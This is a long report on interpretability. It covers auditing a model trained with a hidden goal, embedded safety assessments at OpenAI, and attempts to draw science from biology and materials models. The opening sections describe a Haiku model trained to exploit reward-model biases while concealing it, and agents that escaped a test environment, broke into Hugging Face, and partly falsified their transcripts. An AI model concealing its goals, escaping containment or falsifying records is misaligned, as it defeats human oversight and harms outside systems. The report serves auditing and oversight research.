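To test whether NLAs help an auditor find a hidden goal, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one. Its researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

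The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

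This clearly improves on the other tools, but an auditor would still fail in most attempts. In ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed 72–80% of the time, but the auditor wouldn't know which report to believe. The results also depended heavily on the layer. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer revealed specific biases but never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

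Searching the training data was the strongest baseline. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and NLAs gave no benefit. NLAs did help agents that could search all the data, apparently because those agents looked mostly in the post-training data, which didn't contain the documents. Developers can search their own data, so NLAs are most useful to them when a search doesn't reveal the cause, but outside auditors rarely have the data.

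Cost limits NLAs to audits. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 processors, or about $1,400 at the hourly rate of $2.40 per processor that Goodfire paid in its hallucination experiment. Using an NLA is slow because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so it would have to write about 5 million tokens to read a 10,000-token transcript in full.

### An investigation without the model

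Outside auditors can use these methods only if the developer gives them access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from the agents' message board.

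Henry found no uses of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, so the investigators could not compute the model's activations. They had reason to want evidence besides the transcripts, because METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of those it evaluated.

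But the incident is also an argument for the baseline. OpenAI's report says that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic pledged to allow this, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

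On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can use some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers have, including source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

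Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

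Transluce's task is closer to a conventional audit. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' full written reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access.

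OpenAI has considerable control over what the public learns. It can ask assessors to redact confidential information and delay publication. Its principles for assessors, set out in September, included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because the Hugging Face incident involved a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

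The assessors negotiated some protections. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined. It will also give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

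NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow access and can't read the company's internal messages. Only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

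OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and already have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz notes in OpenAI's favour that it did all this voluntarily.

The dispute grew in December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If Meinke is right, Apollo can't answer the questions it set out to study, which also cover internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's plans to undermine its safeguards.

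The critics are right about the promise, because Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But narrower access could still produce useful findings, and the assessors' reports should show whether it did.

### Selling repairs to the company under audit

Goodfire wants to make AI that people can debug like software, and it sells tools for this to model developers. OpenAI is therefore a potential customer as well as the subject of Goodfire's assessment, and it reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* also lists Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as an investor. Goodfire might soften its public criticism to avoid losing OpenAI's business, or OpenAI might withhold information from a company backed by its rival.

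The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American accounting firms from designing the financial systems of public companies they audit, because they would later have to judge their own work. Goodfire would have the same conflict of interest if it helped fix a training run and then assessed the resulting model. If OpenAI had also trained the model against Goodfire's probes, the probes could have become less reliable, and even an honest auditor could miss a fault.

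OpenAI can check for itself whether a repair works, so the conflict doesn't make Goodfire's debugging less useful to OpenAI. The conflict matters when the public treats Goodfire's findings, or its silence, as evidence that a model is safe.

OpenAI's rules for the four assessors cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Disclosure helps readers judge a report but doesn't remove the conflict. A stronger safeguard would be to have one organisation help with training and another audit the finished model with different tools. The three other assessors could do this audit, but their work depends mostly on tests, training records and written reasoning. The assessor with the clearest brief to look inside the models reports mainly to OpenAI.

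## Extracting scientific knowledge from biology and materials models

Scientists can study models trained on DNA, proteins or crystals with some of the tools that auditors use to find what a language model leaves out of its answers. These scientific models don't answer in words, but they may predict well because they rely on regularities that no scientist has described. Interpretability might reveal those regularities. Goodfire calls this aim "scientific abundance" and considers it a core part of its mission.

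A model can predict well without containing any new scientific knowledge. It may rely on facts already in textbooks, or on artifacts of how a laboratory collected its data. Researchers have to check for both, and check whether ordinary statistics would have produced the same finding with less work.

### Lessons for chess grandmasters

The first good evidence that experts can learn from a model's internals came from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for ideas that human players don't use (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). McGrath, then at DeepMind, was one of the researchers.

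Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations $z_t^+$ along the continuation it preferred with the activations $z_t^-$ along a worse one, and looked for a direction $v$ with

$$v \cdot z_t^+ > v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step $t$. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries, to keep each concept simple. Such a direction represents a possible reason for preferring the first plan.

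To find which of these directions represented useful concepts, the researchers trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it then played similar positions better. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

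Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and still have the better position.

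The grandmasters' improvement is less certain than reported. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023 preprint) reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. No grandmasters studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions for comparison, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, as the researchers acknowledge. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as a failure.

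The method doesn't describe a concept in words. Grandmasters can still learn it from examples, but a biologist usually needs a claim precise enough to test.

### From a feature to a testable claim

In biology, researchers usually start by training a feature dictionary. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) did this for a small version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 treats each amino acid as a token. The dictionaries had 10,240 features for each of the model's six layers.

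To match the features to known biology, Simon and Zou then compared each one with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database that labels the parts of proteins and their functions. They scored the matches with F1, as Goodfire did for Rakuten's filter, but counted a labelled region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. For example, one feature responds to just two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It is active only in these regions but covers only 1.1% of their amino acids, so its ordinary F1 score would be about 0.02. Counting by region raises the score to 1. This is fair to very specific features, but it also makes a high score easier to get.

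Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the 320 numbers in the original activations. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new dictionaries, no features matched these concepts, so the matches depend on what the model learned. Those 320 numbers pass between layers, where even Linsefors expects concepts to share dimensions, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute about neurons.

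Swiss-Prot labels explained fewer than 20% of the features, and the unmatched ones might contain discoveries. A language model described a sample of features, including unmatched ones, and used those descriptions to predict how active each feature would be on other proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real activity. Many features therefore respond to something consistent, but biologists may already know what it is.

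One feature was active on a protein that had no Swiss-Prot label for a pattern called a Nudix box, though another database already listed the pattern. Finding missing labels helps people who maintain databases, but it isn't new biology. Another feature marked possible sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, which Simon and Zou say still need validation.

Some hypotheses of this kind should be fairly easy to test. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features linked to heat resistance in nanobodies (small antibody fragments). The features matched known causes of stability and also pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to it. A laboratory could replace one of these amino acids and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature. Experts still had to interpret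 the features by hand.

A dictionary can also show what a model has failed to learn. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Depending on the model and layer, 29–59% of the features matched known biology, but the score was only 6.2% on a test of whether features respond specifically when researchers disturb a gene. The models seem to have learned which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. A drug company needs to know about control to predict what will happen when a drug blocks a gene's product.

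### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The best-known medical result concerns Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the start-up Prima Mente. The company trained it on human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente used Pleiades to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

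Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, explains how researchers identified what the classifier relied on. Probes could read both the methylation and the length of a fragment from Pleiades's activations, but this didn't show that the classifier used that information. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used attribution to find the features that most affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length.

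Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. But length could plausibly matter because of how DNA is packed. In a cell, DNA is wound around proteins like thread around spools. The part around one spool is about 147 letters long, or 167 with the piece that links it to the next. When a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut the DNA between spools. An excess of shorter fragments could mean the DNA was packed more loosely, leaving more places to cut.

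To test the idea, Goodfire built a logistic regression classifier that used only fragment lengths and didn't need Pleiades. Its candidate inputs were seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, for a total of 2,478. The researchers repeated the selection of inputs on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 chosen at least 90% of the time. They then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate group and compared it with classifiers built the same way from other information.

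| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With 2,478 candidates, about 120 would distinguish patients from healthy people at the usual 5% significance level by chance. Resampling only partly guards against this, because a coincidence among the original people will reappear in most resamples. So the evidence depends mainly on the 25 new people, and that is too few. With 250, the interval around 0.78 would narrow to roughly 0.72–0.84. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap a lot, so part of length's advantage could be luck.

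Fragment length might also reflect how clinics handled the blood. *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) calls for standard procedures before doctors rely on this kind of measurement. Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking the measurements within each person, but acknowledges that fragment length may only correlate with some other difference between the groups.

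On Parkinson's disease data, the combined classifier had an AUROC of 0.51, no better than guessing. Goodfire interprets this as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The classifier would also score this poorly if it didn't work on data from other laboratories, although its success with the 25 people is some evidence against that.

According to Goodfire, nobody had systematically studied fragment length in Alzheimer's, but it was already an established signal in cancer research because tumours tend to release shorter fragments. A researcher who borrowed the idea from cancer could have found the same signal with logistic regression and no large model. Interpretability gave Goodfire a reason to try length before many other possibilities, and the company describes this contribution as "hypothesis triage".

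Goodfire said in January that validation in larger groups was under way. On *Life Sciences*, its page for potential customers, Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences obtained by reverse-engineering a foundation model. That is a strong claim for a result tested on 25 people. A medical test based on the finding would have to compete with blood tests that measure proteins. Goodfire says that the full Pleiades classifier performs about as well as the leading protein measures, but doesn't say this of the simple classifier.

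### Viruses and evolution in Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and its partners trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and the viruses that infect bacteria. Goodfire worked with Arc's scientists to train a feature dictionary for one of the model's layers. One feature responded to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Finding them matters in medicine because they can spread antibiotic resistance.

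*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636 and an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. The conventional tool geNomad, which relies partly on known virus genes, scored about 0.79. The feature worked cleanly on some genomes but was very noisy on others.

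A feature learned without labels did almost as well as a trained classifier, which is impressive, but geNomad is the better choice for a microbiologist who wants to find prophages. Conventional tools may be weaker on viruses unlike any in their databases, and a model's features could be more useful there. When Lindsey and colleagues scanned the genomes with classifiers built on several DNA models, they found 305 possible prophages missing from the published list. After checking each by hand, they considered 22 likely to be real. These candidates came from the classifiers' predictions, so finding them did not require interpreting any features.

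Goodfire also reported that Evo 2's activations encode how closely bacterial species are related. The researchers averaged the activations over samples of each species' genome and connected each species to its nearest neighbours. They measured the distance between two species as the shortest route through these connections. These distances had a correlation of 0.78 with distances on the accepted evolutionary tree. Learning a small set of directions to match the tree raised the correlation to 0.98.

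An outside attempt to reproduce the result, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), found the same general pattern in 2,458 species, but with correlations of only 0.38 and 0.50. The project lasted less than a week and may have used a less balanced selection of species. But it measured the second correlation on the same species it had used for training, which normally makes a result look better, whereas Goodfire had held some groups of species back from training.

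The result is useful mainly as evidence that researchers can recover a large structure from a model without labelled features. They could then look for similar structures where they don't already know the answer. Biologists already had the evolutionary tree, so even a perfect match would not have been a discovery about evolution. Biologists build such trees by comparing DNA sequences, which are similar in closely related species, so a model could place these species close together without using their relationship in its predictions.

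The successful laboratory experiments with Evo 2 used DNA the model had written, not findings about its internals. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that 16 of 285 virus designs produced viruses that reproduced and slowed the growth of their target bacteria.

### Explaining genetic variants

A child with an undiagnosed disease may have a genetic variant that doctors can detect but not interpret. ClinVar, a public database, contains 4.2 million variants, about 2 million of them labeled "uncertain significance". Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a project with Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to predict which variants cause disease and how.

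The researchers ran the normal and altered DNA through Evo 2 and used the difference between the activations. Averaging these differences over all positions would lose information about which changes occur together. If $x_j$ is the difference at position $j$, the probe instead uses, in simplified form,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j x_j^{\top},$$

which contains the average product of every pair of numbers in $x_j$. Suppose there are two positions and two numbers at each. If the differences are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, both numbers average 0.5, and their average product is also 0.5. If the differences are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the averages are the same but the average product is 0. The probe can therefore tell whether two changes happened in the same place.

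The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on about 839,000 variants, better than existing tools. It also reached 0.991 on small insertions and deletions, which weren't in its training data. Experts had already classified the variants in these tests, so variants that are still uncertain are probably harder to classify.

To suggest how a variant causes harm, the researchers trained other probes to recognise known biological elements, such as splice sites, where a cell cuts and joins RNA. If a variant sharply lowers a probe's output, it has probably damaged the element that probe recognises. A language model then turned the list of likely damage into an explanation. On 154 well-studied variants, an LLM judge rated these explanations 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from only basic facts about the variant.

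This baseline is sensible, and the probes clearly added information. But they can only detect mechanisms that biologists have already named. They might show that an unexplained variant acts through one of these, which could help a patient. Goodfire says the predictions still need experimental validation.

Another model, popEVE, has produced more medical evidence through its predictions alone. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* reports that researchers applied it to about 30,000 patients with severe, undiagnosed developmental disorders. The analysis led to a diagnosis in about a third of cases. It also linked 123 more genes to such disorders, and other laboratories have confirmed 25 of them. A hospital buying a model might reasonably prioritize accurate predictions over explanations, though an explanation could help a doctor decide whether to trust a particular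 prediction.

### Searching for new materials

Radical AI, a start-up with a robotic laboratory, worked with Goodfire to improve MatterGen, a model that designs crystals. MatterGen turns random noise into a crystal over many small steps. Goodfire's *Using Self-Correcting Search to Accelerate Materials Discovery* reports that guiding these steps with a probe produced about 30% more viable candidates.

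The aim was to design materials with a band gap of 4–6 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, and it determines what a semiconductor can be used for. A viable candidate also had to be stable, different from the others in its batch, and absent from the training data. The baseline was a version of MatterGen fine-tuned to target a chosen band gap. About 15% of its designs had a band gap in the right range, and only 6.5% met all the conditions.

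Goodfire trained a probe to predict the finished crystal's band gap from MatterGen's activations partway through generation. The software accepts any step that improves the predicted band gap. It sometimes accepts a step that makes the prediction worse, but less often the worse it gets. Accepting a few bad steps helps the search escape dead ends. Unlike the hallucination experiment, this method doesn't change the model's weights.

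The write-up reports an improvement of about 27% in one place and about 30% in another. In either case, the success rate would rise from 6.5% to a little over 8%, or about two more viable candidates per hundred. The advantage held at every strength of fine-tuned guidance the researchers tried, so a badly adjusted baseline doesn't explain it.

But Radical could also get 30% more viable candidates by running the ordinary model 30% longer. The probe therefore saves at most about 23% of the computing time ($1 - 1/1.3$), minus the time spent on rejected steps. Either way, the company can use software to discard the failures before making anything, so the probe mainly saves computing time rather than laboratory work. The saving would be larger if checking each candidate were expensive.

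Goodfire doesn't compare the probe with a separate model that predicts band gaps from the half-finished crystals, so it isn't clear that looking inside MatterGen was necessary. The researchers also estimated the candidate materials' properties by computer and don't report making any of the materials. The method uses what MatterGen has learned, but chemists don't learn anything new from it about why some materials have the right band gap.

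### Who pays for discoveries

Customers in this market mostly build scientific models or work closely with people who do. Prima Mente had just finished training Pleiades when Goodfire's scientists joined its team to set up a system for finding biomarkers. Prima Mente also hopes to design its own drugs, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, so clues to a disease's mechanism could help it choose what to test.

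Some of the customers' money comes from investors and charities rather than sales. Radical AI raised $55 million in a round led by the venture arm of the aerospace company RTX, as Goodfire reported when announcing their partnership. Prima Mente won $1 million in March 2026 in a competition for AI tools for Alzheimer's research, according to AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer’s Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026). These sums show that people will fund the search for new tests and materials, but they don't measure how much people would pay for interpretability.

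Interpretability has some advantages here that it lacks with language models. A company can prompt a chatbot to explain itself or change its behaviour, whereas a DNA model takes DNA as input and can't explain its predictions in words. Customers also usually have full access to the model, because they trained it themselves or downloaded it. Since prompting isn't an option, the cheapest competitor to interpretability is ordinary statistics on the same data, and a careful buyer would have a statistician analyse that data and compare the results.

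Rakuten's filter has to run on every message, but the Alzheimer's classifier needs only 11 measurements and a formula. Once a customer knows which measurements to take and how to combine them, it no longer needs the model or the company that interpreted it. One finding could be worth far more than a year of filtering, but the customer may have to wait years to learn whether the finding is correct.

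Laboratory work limits what customers will pay for a hypothesis. The Cognitive Revolution's *Material Abundance* says that a new material typically takes more than a decade and over $100 million to reach the market. Radical's laboratory can run 100 experiments a day, and its founder, Joseph Krause, argues in Latent Space's *The Self-Driving Lab* that the lasting advantage in materials comes from the laboratory rather than the model. Cheap testing lowers what a company would pay for a hypothesis, as it does for AI developers, so firms that run slow trials on patients have more to gain from one.

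## Choosing which tools and feature dictionaries to release

Much of the evidence about interpretability products depends on published feature dictionaries and training data. Wu and colleagues could compare feature steering with prompting because Google had published feature dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, and Goodfire could trace faults to training examples because Ai2 had published them. A company that pays for interpretability research has to decide what to publish and what to keep for its own products.

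A company can publish any combination of a paper about the method, the code for training a dictionary, the trained dictionary, the labels for its features, and a website where people can browse them. In 2024, for example, OpenAI described how it had trained a dictionary on GPT-4. It released the code and dictionaries for the much smaller GPT-2, but not the GPT-4 dictionary.

### What a dictionary costs to reproduce

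Google DeepMind's first set of dictionaries is a good case for estimating costs, because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the training in detail. They trained dictionaries with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens each. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, so one dictionary took about

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \times 0.045 \text{ seconds} \approx 24 \text{ hours}.$$

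This is 195 chip-hours, or about $470 at the $2.40 an hour that Goodfire paid for processors in its hallucination experiment. The activations for one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model take up about 100 tebibytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a common cloud price, storing them costs about $2,200 a month, several times as much as the training. A small laboratory could avoid the storage cost by computing activations as it needs them, but it would have to recompute them for every new attempt.

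A university could afford one such dictionary, but the full release was much larger, with more than 2,000 dictionaries and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues used over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3, or roughly 1,400 times the computing for the single dictionary. At the same hourly rate, that would cost about $650,000, before storage and salaries. A single dictionary is a poor substitute for the full release because researchers need dictionaries for many layers to trace how a model arrives at an answer.

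Labels are cheaper. If a language model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each feature at $0.50 per million tokens, labelling 131,072 features costs about $130, and labelling all 30 million features in the release costs about $30,000. Using a leading model would cost several times more, and so would testing whether the labels are right.

A website costs money for as long as it stays online, particularly if users can run models on it. Neuronpedia, the main public site for browsing features, limits each user to 120 requests an hour for NLAs, which turn activations into text. According to Neuronpedia's blog, each request covers up to 16 tokens. Using an NLA on every token of a 10,000-token transcript would therefore take more than five hours.

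Methods are usually the easiest thing to copy once someone has published them. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested to Goodfire's founders that some secrets in AI are worth tens of millions of dollars and would fit in three sentences. A company could therefore lose a product by publishing a short description of a training method, even though it can release an expensive feature dictionary with little loss.

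### What companies have released

Gemma Scope's licence lets anyone use the dictionaries, including commercially. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a much larger successor for the Gemma 3 models, which required about 110 petabytes of storage. The new release covers every layer of ten models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, a related kind of network that researchers use to trace computations from layer to layer.

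Goodfire released dictionaries for one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains that Ember, its paid steering service, used these dictionaries. In April 2025 the company released two more for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Few researchers can run a model that large, so Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* also offered databases of the passages that most activate each feature. People could use the databases to study what the features respond to without running R1, but not to steer the model.

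Anthropic has mostly released tools for other companies' models. Members of its fellowship programme led work on a library that draws attribution graphs for open models, with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Anthropic announced that people could make and share these graphs on Neuronpedia without writing code. In May 2026 Anthropic also released its NLA training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

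Neuronpedia now hosts more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data for researchers to download. Decode also maintains SAELens, a free library for training dictionaries. Outside researchers have contributed dictionaries for several Qwen models and for Ai2's Olmo 3 32B.

| Company | Released | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Any dictionaries for Gemini |
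| Anthropic | Circuit-tracing library; NLA code; NLAs for open models | Full dictionaries and NLAs for Claude |
| OpenAI | Training code; dictionaries for GPT-2 | The GPT-4 dictionary |
| Goodfire | Dictionaries for two Llama models and DeepSeek R1 | Some of its methods for guiding training |

Lieberum and colleagues point out that work on proprietary models is hard for other researchers to build on. Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's NLA method on Gemma, for example, but they can't check what it found in Claude.

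### Why a dictionary fits only one model

A dictionary's encoder multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, so it depends on what each number represents in the model it was trained on. Suppose a model has two numbers per activation and uses the first for French text and the second for the past tense. Another model, trained from a different random start, might use them the other way round. If a researcher applied the first model's dictionary to the second model, the past-tense feature would be active whenever the text was French. Real models differ in more complicated ways, and their activations often have different lengths, which makes the multiplication impossible.

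A dictionary is easier to make for a model when a closely related model already has one. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that Google's team took its dictionaries for the base versions of Gemma 3 and trained them further to fit the chat versions. But the team still needed a separate dictionary for each version, size and layer.

Outsiders can make full use of a feature dictionary only if they can compute the model's activations. If Anthropic published a complete dictionary for Claude, outsiders couldn't use it to study a conversation, because they can't compute Claude's activations. They could read the labels and example passages, but these might reveal private data or let competitors learn what Anthropic had trained the model to do. Publishing the dictionary would therefore carry some risk for Anthropic and help researchers only a little.

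Releasing a dictionary also ties users to a model. A company that has built fifty filters on Llama features must find equivalent features and retest every filter if it moves to Qwen. Free dictionaries therefore attract people to the models that have them, which benefits the models' owners. Academic work such as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) draws on Gemma Scope 2, and ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, planned to switch its exercises to it from the original Gemma Scope.

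An open dictionary protects users if the company that made it withdraws its product. When Goodfire withdrew Ember, anyone who had downloaded the dictionaries and the Llama models could keep using the same features on their own computers, which they could not have done if the dictionaries had been private.

If neurons can replace feature dictionaries, the neuron labels will be the main thing to release or withhold, because anyone who downloads a model also gets its neurons. In November 2026, Goodfire published an atlas of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

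### What companies gain by publishing

Outside checking helps customers but is a commercial risk for sellers. For example, a company selling feature steering might have preferred not to make the AxBench test possible, but its customers were better off knowing the result.

Publishing can also bring in staff and customers. Goodfire ended its announcement of the Llama dictionaries by inviting companies to get in touch about their own models. A widely used tool can become a standard. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and Neuronpedia's browser for them follows Anthropic's HeadVis specification. Anthropic's researchers can therefore compare their findings more easily with work done elsewhere.

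### What Goodfire keeps private

Goodfire's early restrictions were mainly meant to prevent misuse. Before launching Ember, the company removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content and malicious behaviour, and let safety researchers apply for access to them. This kind of restriction works only on a hosted service, because anyone who downloads a complete dictionary can look for the harmful features and label them.

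Since then, Goodfire has become more secretive about training. McGrath's February 2026 essay doesn't explain the algorithms that let a model learn maths without the pirate speech. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he gave two reasons for being "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist". One was commercial, and the other was that Goodfire wants to be able to stop if the research proves dangerous. Stopping would be too late if it had already published everything except the last step.

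McGrath explained the commercial problem more fully in comments on *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. A leading AI developer would probably have to change its training system to use one of these methods, and Goodfire could hardly arrange that without revealing how the method works. The developer would then have the skills and a large financial incentive to continue without Goodfire.

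In the same discussion, a critic objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath called the concern fair and said that the company's default paperwork no longer included them. Such agreements matter because outsiders who can't examine a method depend more on employees being free to criticise it.

Goodfire later published some of the work it had kept secret. In the March interview, Balsam mentioned unpublished work on faults that models learn from preference data, and Goodfire published *Anatomy of Post-Training* on that subject in June. It also published full papers on its hallucination and reward-hacking research. McGrath's essay says that Goodfire expects to release "substantial amounts" of its interpretability work, partly because auditors will need a variety of tools. But Goodfire can't freely publish what it finds inside OpenAI.

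### Whether publishing could speed up dangerous AI

Researchers were arguing about secrecy before Goodfire existed. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) asked whether publishing could advance AI capabilities faster than safety. Understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve, and they expected the most useful tools for safety to also be the most useful for capabilities. They acknowledged that interpretability had contributed to very few improvements so far, but thought this might only be because the field was still too weak to have much effect.

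They also expected a few publications to have most of the effect, so five harmless papers would be little evidence that a sixth was safe to publish. They recommended publishing work widely if it had little potential to improve capabilities, and showing riskier work to a few trusted people and organisations first.

One case behind the debate was H3, a language-model design whose creators had drawn on interpretability research. In a later comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that he knew of no real advance from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Stanford researcher Christopher Potts, credits many fundamental improvements to close study of attention, the mechanism by which models combine information from different tokens. Both claims can be true, because Potts counts informal analysis by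 engineers as interpretability, and Chan probably had that less in mind.

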